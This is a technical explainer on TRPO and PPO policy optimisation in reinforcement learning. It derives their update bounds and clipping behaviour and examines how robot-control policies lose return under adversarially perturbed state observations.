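# TRPO and PPO under perturbed observations: update limits, lower bounds and robustness tests

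## Policies, returns and wrong observations

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Both train a *policy*, a rule that turns what the program observes into what it does next. They change the policy in small steps because the data for each step come from the old policy and become a poor guide once the new policy differs much from it. Neither algorithm accounts for wrong observations. Sensors have errors and an attacker may alter their readings, so researchers increasingly study how much reward a policy trained this way can lose when its observations are wrong.

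*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO and used it to teach simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. TRPO limits how much the policy can change on average in each update, which makes the optimisation fairly elaborate. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced this limit with a clipped objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle. They objected to TRPO mostly on practical grounds, because it is complicated and does not work with networks that contain random noise or that share parameters between the policy and other outputs. PPO can be added to an existing program by changing a few lines. It also beat the other methods on almost all of seven simulated robot tasks. PPO won 30 of 49 Atari games when scores were averaged over all of training, but only 19 when they were averaged over the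 last 100 episodes, compared with 28 for a rival method called ACER. PPO probably became the usual choice as much for its convenience as for its performance.

### The robot and its return

In a physics simulation of a two-legged robot, the *state* s at each time step lists the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and the *action* a lists the torques that its motors apply. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward* r, a single number. In the TRPO experiments, a hopping robot's reward at each step was its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, plus 1 if it had not fallen. Such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability P(s′ | s, a) of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

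The *return* is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Theorems about TRPO and PPO concern this discounted sum. Tables of experimental results usually list the undiscounted total over an episode, which is why a good simulated walker can score above 4,000.

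A *stochastic policy* π(a | s) gives a probability to every action in every state. For the robot tasks, the PPO paper used a small neural network that takes in the state and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over torques, with adjustable standard deviations. At each step, the program draws torques from this distribution. The mean is the policy's current best choice of torques, and the spread makes the robot try values on either side of it.

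The *value* V(s) is the average return from state s when the robot follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and then follows the policy. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. If the average return from the robot's present posture is 80, and a firmer push with the ankle would raise it to 83, the push has an advantage of 3.

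### The policy gradient and its noise

A policy gradient method adjusts the network's parameters θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. The usual estimate of the direction is

ĝ = average over t of [ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

where the average runs over a batch of recorded time steps and Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage. For a single torque with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A torque above the mean that turned out well therefore pulls the mean upwards, and one that turned out badly pushes it down.

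The estimate is noisy because the program has to infer the advantage from the rewards that followed, which depend on hundreds of later random torques as well as on the one in question. A mediocre push just before a lucky stretch of walking gets too much credit. Larger batches help slowly, since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent samples. Subtracting the value V(s) from the return helps more, because it changes the multipliers on the gradients from returns such as 83 and 77 to +3 and −3 while keeping the expected direction the same. In practice, V(s) is the output of a trained network and has errors of its own.

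Taking many gradient steps on one batch saves data, but the PPO paper reports that it often leads to "destructively large policy updates". TRPO and PPO include limits to prevent such updates.

### Two measures of difference

Limiting a change in the policy requires a way to measure it. For two distributions p and q over actions, the *total variation distance* is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

with an integral in place of the sum when torques are continuous. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, under p, of log(p(a)/q(a)). It is also 0 for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and generally changes when p and q swap places.

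Proofs about returns tend to need total variation, while KL is easier to compute. For two Gaussians over one torque with the same spread, KL is simply (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states Pinsker's inequality as KL ≥ 2·TV², where TV is the total variation distance. The TRPO paper uses a weaker version, TV² ≤ KL. For two Gaussians with σ = 0.2 and means 0.1 apart, KL is 0.125. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that TV is at most 0.25, and the weaker version that it is at most about 0.35. The exact value is about 0.20. When KL exceeds 2, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, because its upper bound is above 1 and TV can never exceed 1.

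### When the observation is wrong

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and most later work uses their definition. An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an *adversary* ν, a rule that replaces the true state s with a perturbed observation ν(s), and a set B(s) of permitted replacements.

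1. The robot is in state s.
2. The policy receives ν(s) and draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)).
3. The simulator computes the reward and the next state from the true s and the action a.

The perturbation affects the robot only through the torques the policy chooses, so a policy that gives the same distribution of torques at s and at ν(s) for every state s loses no return. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) therefore uses the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all ŝ in B(s).

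TRPO limits the difference between two policies at the same state, whereas an observation perturbation changes the state that a single policy sees. The same formulas measure both effects. Suppose a toy controller's mean torque is 10 times the tilt of the torso, with standard deviation σ = 0.2, and the tilt is 0.05. An update that raises the factor from 10 to 10.2 moves the mean torque from 0.50 to 0.51. The KL divergence is 0.00125, an eighth of the limit δ = 0.01 on average KL in the TRPO experiments. If the original controller instead receives a sensor reading of zero tilt, its mean torque falls from 0.50 to 0, the KL divergence is 3.1, and the total variation is about 0.79. A long series of small updates can produce a controller this sensitive to observation errors.

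Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. This assumption covers a constant sensor bias, but not an error that builds up during an episode or an attacker who waits for a particular moment.

The set B(s) needs a limit too, or the adversary could report anything. In most experiments it is a box: every entry of the observation may shift by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*, and all entries may shift at once. (PPO's clip range, which its paper also calls ε, is a separate number, written c here.) For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply the box to normalised observations, which in common practice means that each entry has been rescaled by its typical variation. A budget of 0.075 then allows an error of 7.5 per cent of that variation in each entry. The total displacement the box allows grows with the number of entries, n, because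 its corners lie √n·ε from the true state. With ε = 0.075, the maximum is 0.25 for 11 entries and 1.45 for 376. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also considers a round ball, which limits the total displacement itself. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, allow only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, which changes what one can prove.

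### Changed dynamics and partial observability

Perturbed observations are easy to confuse with other kinds of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, sorts disturbances by whether they enter through the observation, the action, or the environment itself.

If the robot's torso becomes heavier or the floor more slippery, the observations remain correct and the transition probabilities change. The usual model is the robust MDP, in which the policy should do well under the worst transition probabilities in a set 𝒫. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its objective as

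J(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

When the physics changes, the policy still receives a correct observation, but its torques have unexpected effects. An observation perturbation leaves the physics unchanged and gives the policy a wrong state. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the policy chooses a torque from a correct observation and an adversary adds an error of at most ε to that torque, so ε limits the torque error directly. With a perturbed observation, the torque error depends on how sensitive the policy is to its input. The toy controller above turned an observation error of 0.05 into a torque error of 0.5.

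In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), each state produces observations with fixed probabilities, and a policy with memory can combine several observations to estimate the state better. A fixed ν fits this model, but the search for the worst ν does not, because the worst ν depends on the policy under attack. Zhang and colleagues reject the POMDP as a model for this reason. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) falls between the two settings. It starts from a POMDP with a nominal observation model and a fixed policy, and calculates how far the real observation probabilities may deviate from the nominal ones.

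### The MuJoCo tasks

Nearly all the continuous-control experiments use a few simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and each robot has to move forward.

| Task | Body | Torques | Observation entries | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moving in a vertical plane | 3 | 11 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a plane | 6 | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner, in a plane | 6 | 17 | 0.15 |
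| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 27 or 111 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | legs and arms, in three dimensions | 17 | 348 or 376 | 0.075 |

The budgets for the first four tasks come from Li and colleagues, and the Humanoid budget comes from Zhang and colleagues. Observation sizes depend on the software version. EnvPool, a library that runs these tasks, lists 27 entries for current versions of Ant and 111 for an older version that includes contact forces. Gymnasium's Humanoid page lists 348 entries, while Zhang and colleagues used 376. Since a longer observation gives an adversary more entries to perturb, results from different versions are not strictly comparable, even at the same ε.

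Hopper is the simplest of the five. According to the Gym documentation, it has a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges, each driven by a torque between −1 and 1. In Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, an episode lasts 1,000 steps by default but ends early if the torso drops too low or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. One badly timed error can end the episode, and the robot then loses all the reward it would still have earned.

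### Random or adversarial, in training or afterwards

Adversarial noise can do much more damage than random noise from the same box. Suppose a mean torque is a weighted sum of n observation entries, with weights of equal size. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with √n. An adversary pushes every entry to the edge of the box in the harmful direction, so the sum grows with n. If the random noise is spread evenly over the box, the adversary's effect is typically √(3n) times larger, or about 7 times with 17 entries and 34 times with 376. Real policies are not linear, but experiments show a gap of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues tested *plain PPO*, meaning PPO trained on true observations with no robustness measure ("vanilla PPO" in many papers), on Walker2d. Its *natural return*, the return with true observations, was 4,620. Random noise lowered it to 4,480 and the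 strongest attack to 914. On Ant, Li and colleagues measured 5,381 for an ordinarily trained policy, 5,329 under random noise and −3,107 under the worst attack. The lowest figure in such a test is the *worst attacked return*, the minimum over the attacks tried, and the true worst case may be lower.

In the results above, the adversary perturbed the observations only at deployment, after training had ended. It therefore faced a fixed policy, and the loss is a property of that one policy. A perturbation during training also affects the gradient, because the program evaluates log πθ(aₜ | ·) and the value estimate at the wrong state. The resulting policy may be worse, or it may have adapted to the errors. A real robot with a poor sensor faces both kinds of perturbation, since it learns from faulty readings and later acts on them.

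## How TRPO limits an update and what its lower bound guarantees

TRPO uses each batch of data, collected with the old policy π, to choose a new policy π′. Schulman and colleagues proved an *update bound*, a lower bound on the new policy's return J(π′) that depends only on the old policy and how far the two policies differ. Kakade and Langford (2002) had proved an earlier form for a narrow class of updates in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. TRPO approximates the procedure that the bound justifies, but at the settings used in the TRPO experiments, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

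### From advantages to the bound

The derivation starts from an exact identity, in which A is the advantage under the old policy:

J(π′) = J(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ], with states and actions generated by π′

The advantage A(s, a) is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the old policy's value function. Summing the discounted terms over an episode run with the new policy cancels every V except that of the starting state, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from that state.

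The identity needs the states that π′ visits, and π′ has not run yet. Schulman and colleagues therefore substitute the states that π visited, which gives the *surrogate objective*

L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here ρ(s) is the old policy's expected number of visits to s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. At π′ = π, L and J have the same value and the same gradient, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J, but the gradient doesn't determine how small the step has to be. For example, if the new policy makes a hopping robot push off harder, the robot may land in postures the old policy almost never reached, and L gives those postures almost no weight.

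Kakade and Langford controlled this error with conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α at each step and a greedier one with probability α. The new policy's return is at least L minus a penalty proportional to α². Mixed policies are unwieldy in practice, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies, where α is the largest total variation distance between them in any state.

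In the proof, both policies use the same random numbers in a way that makes them choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every state. Let A_max be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

1. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αA_max in size. The old policy's average advantage is 0 by definition, so only the cases in which the two actions differ contribute, and two advantages can differ by at most 2A_max.
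2. Before step t, the two runs have chosen different actions at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. Until they do, they are in the same state and L makes no error.
3. After a disagreement the runs may be in different states, whose average advantages differ by at most 4αA_max. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αA_max(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).
4. Adding these errors with weights γᵗ gives a total of at most 4γA_max α²/(1 − γ)².

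The error grows with α² because it takes two disagreements to produce it. One sends the runs to different states, and another makes the average advantage there differ from zero. With α = 0.01, the runs may already have separated by step 100 with a probability of up to 63 per cent. Replacing α² by KL, through the inequality TV² ≤ KL, gives the bound in its usual form:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · maxₛ KL(π(· | s) ‖ π′(· | s)), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

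*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the KL divergence in the opposite direction would work equally well, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the same total variation distance using either direction.

Maximising the lower bound at every update never lowers the return. Setting π′ = π makes the bound equal to J(π), so its maximum is at least J(π), and the new return is at least that maximum. This argument requires exact advantages, and it applies only to natural returns because both policies receive the true state.

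### What the bound is worth at γ = 0.99

The TRPO experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. With this γ, the coefficient C is 4 × 0.99 × A_max/0.0001, or 39,600 A_max, so the penalty for an update with a maximum KL of 0.01 is 396 A_max.

The surrogate cannot rise by nearly that much. Its gain per step is at most 2αA_max, and the discount weights sum to 100, so the total gain is at most 200αA_max. Pinsker's inequality limits α to √(0.01/2), or about 0.071, so the total gain is at most about 14 A_max. The table gives the same calculation for smaller updates, in units of A_max.

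| KL | Penalty | Largest possible surrogate gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396 | 14.1 |
| 0.001 | 39.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.00001 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The two columns cross at a KL of (1 − γ)²/(8γ²), about 0.000013, which is nearly 800 times smaller than δ. Below that point, the bound can guarantee only a small gain, at most A_max/(8γ), or 0.13 A_max, per update. For the toy controller with σ = 0.2, a KL of 0.000013 allows the mean torque to move by 0.001, compared with 0.028 for a KL of 0.01.

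Some of the slack comes from algebra. Keeping the exact sum in step 4 and using the stronger form of Pinsker's inequality reduces the penalty at a KL of 0.01 from 396 to about 25 A_max. That still exceeds 14, and the crossing point rises only to about 0.0002. The rest of the slack comes from the worst-case assumption that two runs stay as different as possible forever once they separate. A walking robot probably recovers from many slightly different pushes within a few steps.

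The problem gets worse as γ approaches 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the guaranteed improvement tends to minus infinity, even when multiplied by 1 − γ to express it as reward per step. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the radius of the region within which the theory allows an update as (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is 0 at γ = 1, so the policy could not change. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that TRPO nevertheless performs best in experiments when γ is close to 1, and derives bounds that remain finite there. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) reduces the factor 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ), with an unspecified constant, but requires a starting distribution that gives every state some minimum probability, which excludes a hopper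 that always starts upright.

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same difficulty with long outputs. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the classical bounds, whose error grows with the square of the length, guarantee nothing for long tasks, and derives tighter ones. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still builds on the original bound, provided the change in policy stays controlled, which is a very strict condition at γ = 0.99.

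### The algorithm and where it departs from the theory

With the theoretical value of C, the steps would be far too small to be useful. A smaller penalty coefficient proved hard to choose reliably, so Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit, maximising L subject to KL ≤ δ. This change loses the guarantee, because δ = 0.01 is chosen by hand and has no connection to A_max or γ. Their experiments still support the limit in practice. TRPO learned to hop and walk forwards, while the natural policy gradient, an older method that moves in nearly the same direction with a fixed coefficient, learned neither, even with the best of several step sizes.

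TRPO's second departure from the theorem is that it limits the average KL over the states in the batch, because the maximum over all states, which the theorem requires, is impractical to compute. Suppose the toy controller's tilt is almost always 0.05. An average KL of 0.01 then lets its factor rise from 10 to about 10.57. In a rare state with a tilt of 0.2, where Hopper is about to fall, the same change produces a KL of 0.16. Schulman and colleagues found that the maximum version learned somewhat more slowly, but they compared the two limits only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, which is weak evidence for robots with many joints.

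Sampling is the third. TRPO runs the old policy and estimates the surrogate as an average of

[π′(a | s)/π(a | s)] · Q̂(s, a)

over the recorded steps. The fraction is the *probability ratio*, which corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions. Using action values Q instead of advantages changes the objective only by a constant. In the "single path" variant, Q̂ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The "vine" variant returns the simulator to selected states and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy estimates but is impossible on most physical robots. Either way the theorem's exact advantages have become estimates, and an update can raise the estimated surrogate while lowering the true one. The TRPO experiments kept this error down with very large batches: Hopper used a million simulated steps for each of its 200 updates.

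The fourth departure is that TRPO optimises a linear approximation of the surrogate, with gradient g, and approximates the average KL by a quadratic, ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the network's parameters. The *Fisher information matrix* F describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as each parameter moves. The best direction x solves Fx = g. For Hopper's 4,806 parameters, F has 23 million entries, so the program uses the *conjugate gradient* method, which solves the system by repeatedly multiplying F by a vector, without storing F. Ten iterations were enough. The program then scales x by √(2δ/(xᵀFx)) so that the quadratic equals δ.

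Since TRPO computes its step from a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL, it finishes with a line search. It computes the actual surrogate and average KL on the batch at the proposed parameters, and shortens the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. The line search corrects for errors in the approximations, but it estimates the surrogate from data collected under the old policy, so checking whether the return has risen still requires running the new one.

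A weaker guarantee does survive the move from maximum to average KL. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived such a result, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a closely related one while extending TRPO to tasks with safety constraints. Let Ā_max be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. An exactly solved update with an average KL of at most δ satisfies

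J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) · γĀ_max/(1 − γ)²

The old policy meets the constraint with a surrogate gain of 0, so the chosen policy has a surrogate gain of at least 0, and only the error term remains in the lower bound. The formula therefore limits the loss but does not guarantee a gain. Achiam and colleagues take it as evidence that TRPO's choice of limit is principled. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, however, the formula allows a loss of 1,400 Ā_max, while the identity at the start of the derivation already limits the loss to Ā_max/(1 − γ), or 100 Ā_max. The formula gives a tighter limit only when δ is below about 0.00005.

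### Allowing for a finite batch

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, dealt with the third departure by adding the sampling error to the bound. They treat each recorded step as one noisy sample of the gradient. They assume that the samples are independent and that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution. With probability at least 1 − p, the true gradient then lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate ĝ. The size of the ellipsoid is proportional to Rₙ, where

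Rₙ² = [d + 2√(d · log(1/p)) + 2 · log(1/p)]/n

for d parameters and n samples. With 5,000 parameters, 1,000 samples and p = 0.05, Rₙ is about 2.3. With 50,000 samples it falls to 0.32.

Assuming the least favourable gradient in the ellipsoid gives a lower bound on the improvement from a parameter change Δ:

ĝ · Δ − [γĀ_max/(1 − γ)²] · √(ΔᵀFΔ) − κRₙ · √(ΔᵀΣΔ)

The middle term is the quadratic approximation of the penalty from Achiam and colleagues. The last term is new. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient samples and κ is a constant from the sub-Gaussian assumption, so this penalty is largest in directions where the samples vary most. The theorem holds only up to the errors of the linear and quadratic approximations, and it does not bound those errors. Also, consecutive steps of one episode are not independent samples.

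Like TRPO, the resulting algorithm, Uncertainty-Aware TRPO (UA-TRPO), drops the penalties. It limits a weighted sum of the two quadratic forms, with the weight chosen so that the average KL between successive policies matches TRPO's. Its guarantee in practice is therefore no stronger than TRPO's, and the evidence for UA-TRPO comes from experiments.

Queeney and colleagues trained TRPO and UA-TRPO on Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 50 random seeds each. They used only 1,000 environment steps per update, sometimes a single episode, whereas earlier implementations typically used between 5,000 and 50,000. Almost 40 per cent of the updates TRPO proposed had at least twice the intended KL, and almost 20 per cent had at least three times, before the line search shortened them. UA-TRPO's updates were mostly close to the intended size. Average returns differed significantly only on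 Hopper, where UA-TRPO did better and the average return over the worst fifth of TRPO's runs fell as training went on.

The clearest difference appeared when the experimenters shifted every entry of the gradient estimate by one standard error in the harmful direction. UA-TRPO's average return was then 98 per cent higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 66 per cent higher on Walker2d, and it had a significant advantage on Hopper too. Part of the gap may be due to tuning, because they tuned UA-TRPO's limit based on average performance but took TRPO's settings from earlier work. They disturbed only the gradient during training, not the observations.

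### Raising the return of bad episodes

All the bounds above concern the average return, and a policy with a good average can still fail badly in some episodes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, therefore maximise

B = J(π) − kV(π)

where V(π) is here the variance of the return across episodes and k is a chosen constant. An inequality of the Chebyshev type, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, shows that an episode's return is at least B with probability no less than 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1). The constant ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has.

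For a policy with mean return 80 and variance 100, k = 0.3 gives B = 50. If no policy has a variance below 100, the formula guarantees that at least 90 per cent of episodes return 50 or more. If some policy has a variance of only 1, the guarantee falls to 8 per cent, although the original policy's true probability of returning 50 or more is unchanged. The guarantee can therefore be nearly useless in a task where some policy, perhaps a bad one, gets almost the same return every time.

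Zhao and colleagues construct a lower bound on B and maximise it at each update. They combine the lower bound on J from *Constrained Policy Optimization* with upper bounds on two parts of the variance: the spread of returns from a given starting state and the spread of average returns between starting states. The resulting bound equals B at the old policy, so maximising it cannot lower B. The proof assumes bounded rewards and exact values for quantities such as the largest advantage.

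As implemented, Absolute Policy Optimization (APO) replaces the KL penalty on the average return with a limit δ, treats some of the theoretical terms as adjustable settings, and replaces the theorem's maxima with averages over states. These changes remove the guarantee for the same reasons as in TRPO. APO's extra terms added less than 5 per cent to TRPO's running time.

Zhao and colleagues measured APO's worst and average reward on 62 Atari games and on 12 tasks from GUARD, a set of simulated robot problems built on MuJoCo. Late in training, APO had the highest worst reward in 27 games, PPO in 20 and TRPO in 10. On the GUARD tasks, APO won 9, TRPO 2 and PPO 1. APO's counts for average reward were almost the same, at 29 games and 9 GUARD tasks. It therefore seems to be a better optimiser overall on these tasks, but the counts don't show that it helps bad episodes more than typical ones, or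 how large each win was. The agents received true observations, so the bad episodes came from ordinary randomness.

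## How PPO's clipped objective works and in what sense it is pessimistic

PPO makes several passes, called *epochs*, of gradient ascent on each batch of data, so the policy can change a lot before new data arrive. TRPO prevents this by checking its single step against a KL limit. PPO instead modifies the surrogate objective so that a recorded action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has changed enough in the direction that raises the objective. The modified surrogate is pessimistic in that it never exceeds the ordinary one on the same data, but it is not a lower bound on the return, even when all observations are correct.

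### The objective in four cases

Let w be the probability ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s) of a recorded action. Every ratio is 1 when an update begins. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues maximise

average over t of min( wₜÂₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Âₜ )

The clip function returns w unchanged if it is between 1 − c and 1 + c, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that interval. With the usual c = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases are possible outside it.

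| Ratio w | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | none |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 (unclipped) | makes the action more probable |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 (unclipped) | makes the action less probable |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | none |

If a good action is already 50 per cent more probable, making it even more probable does not increase the objective, because the clipped ratio stays at 1.2. The same holds for making a bad action even rarer when its probability has already halved. If a good action has become rarer or a bad one more common, the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back in the right direction.

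Without the minimum, the gradient would vanish in all four cases, so the mistakes would remain. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

### What the lower bound covers

The clipped surrogate takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. The two are equal as long as no ratio has left the clipping interval in the direction that increases the surrogate. Schulman and colleagues state this lower bound when they derive the objective. In their introduction they make a stronger claim, that the objective is a "pessimistic estimate (i.e., lower bound) of the performance of the policy", which is not true in general.

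A two-step task shows why. The robot first steps left or right, and the old policy picks each with probability 0.5. After a left step it chooses between two actions that pay 10 and 0. After a right step it chooses between two that pay 10.5 and −0.5. The old policy picks each of these with probability 0.5 too, so both sides are worth 5 on average and the return is 5. Suppose an update changes three probabilities:

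- stepping left rises from 0.5 to 0.6
- the better action on the left falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so that side is now worth 4
- the better action on the right rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so that side is now worth 6.1

Every ratio is 0.8 or 1.2, so clipping changes nothing. The surrogate still weights the two sides equally, as the old policy did, and predicts a gain of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.05. The actual return is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6.1 = 4.84, a loss of 0.16. The clipped surrogate has the same error because it uses the states that the old policy visited. In practice it also uses estimated advantages, so it is a lower bound only on an estimate.

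A true lower bound on the return needs a penalty for the change in visited states, as in TRPO's theory. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, derived one that uses probability ratios:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ [ E(wA) − (γA_max/(1 − γ)) · E|w − 1| ] / (1 − γ)

The averages are over the old policy's states and actions. Since the old policy's average advantage is 0, E(wA) can be at most A_max · E|w − 1|. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99 times that amount, so this bound can never guarantee an improvement. Sun and colleagues say the theoretical coefficient would make the steps too small, but at this γ the bound is highest with no step at all. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar bound that replaces A_max with Ā_max, the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. Ā_max shrinks as the update shrinks, so this version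 can guarantee small gains. PPO's objective contains neither penalty.

Descriptions of PPO often miss that clipping alone does not guarantee improvement. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "monotonic improvement within a trust region" as the result of clipping. The survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, correctly notes that the clipped surrogate without a KL term is not generally a lower bound and that the guarantee of improvement is lost.

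The clipped surrogate is even less informative about the return under perturbed observations. It contains π′(a | s) only at observations in the batch. If an adversary replaces s with ŝ, the torques come from π′(· | ŝ), which does not enter the objective unless ŝ is also in the batch. At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, so the surrogate shows no change from the natural return. Yet an attack can remove most of that return, as it did for plain PPO on Walker2d. The surrogate can therefore be far too optimistic about the return under attack even before the policy changes. Later worst-case versions of the clipped objective include perturbed observations and are meant to correct this.

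### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

A *trust region* is a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be a reasonable guide. If the ratio w stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every possible action, PPO would have a good trust region. The total variation distance, which is half the average of |w − 1|, would be at most 0.1 in every state, and the KL divergence would be at most about 0.02, twice TRPO's usual limit.

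Clipping does not keep the probability ratios inside the clipping interval, because it removes gradients without adding any that would pull a ratio back. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the first gradient step of each update is identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate, because every ratio is still 1. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the size of the surrogate's gradient, and the step alone can move ratios outside the interval.

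Later steps can push the ratios of clipped samples further from 1, because all the samples share one set of network parameters. In the toy controller, the mean torque is 10 times the tilt, with standard deviation 0.2. The batch contains many states with a tilt of 0.05 and a few with a tilt of 0.2, and in each state a torque one standard deviation above the mean had a positive advantage. Raising the factor from 10 to about 10.2 brings the ratio at the larger tilt to 1.2, and those samples stop contributing to the gradient. The samples at the smaller tilt keep raising the factor until it reaches about 10.8. At that point, the ratio at the larger tilt is about 1.6, and the KL divergence there is about 0.33.

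Wang and colleagues proved the general result that a small enough step along the gradient of the whole objective moves a clipped ratio further out if that gradient has a component in the direction that moves the ratio outwards. This condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of the about one million samples they checked, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum can also move a clipped ratio further out, since they continue to apply gradients from before the clipping began.

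Wang and colleagues proved that even when the ratio of one recorded action stays within the interval, the KL divergence in that state can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the old policy has mean torque 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the recorded torque is 0. A new policy with mean 0.043 and standard deviation 0.02 gives that torque the same probability density, so w = 1, but the KL divergence is about 49. Xie and colleagues consider this an extreme case, because a large batch contains many different actions, and a new policy can rarely match the old densities of all of them while differing greatly elsewhere.

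The clipping interval also treats common and rare actions differently. *BandPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that a fixed interval lets an action's probability change only in proportion to its old value. With c = 0.2, if a good action starts at probability 0.01, clipping stops rewarding further increases once it reaches 0.012. For an action that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Good actions that the old policy rarely tried therefore become more common only slowly.

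### How far the ratios and the KL divergence drift

Schulman and colleagues found that PPO's first update on Hopper produced a policy with a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the initial one. Later studies that followed whole training runs found much larger changes in individual ratios. With c = 0.2, Wang and colleagues measured maximum ratios above 4 on all their MuJoCo tasks. On Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher (a simple arm-reaching task), more than 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the interval at the end of an update. Sun and colleagues recorded ratios from about 0.007 to 4.5 on Ant, although they used c = 0.1 and gradually lowered the learning rate. The range widened with more epochs per batch.

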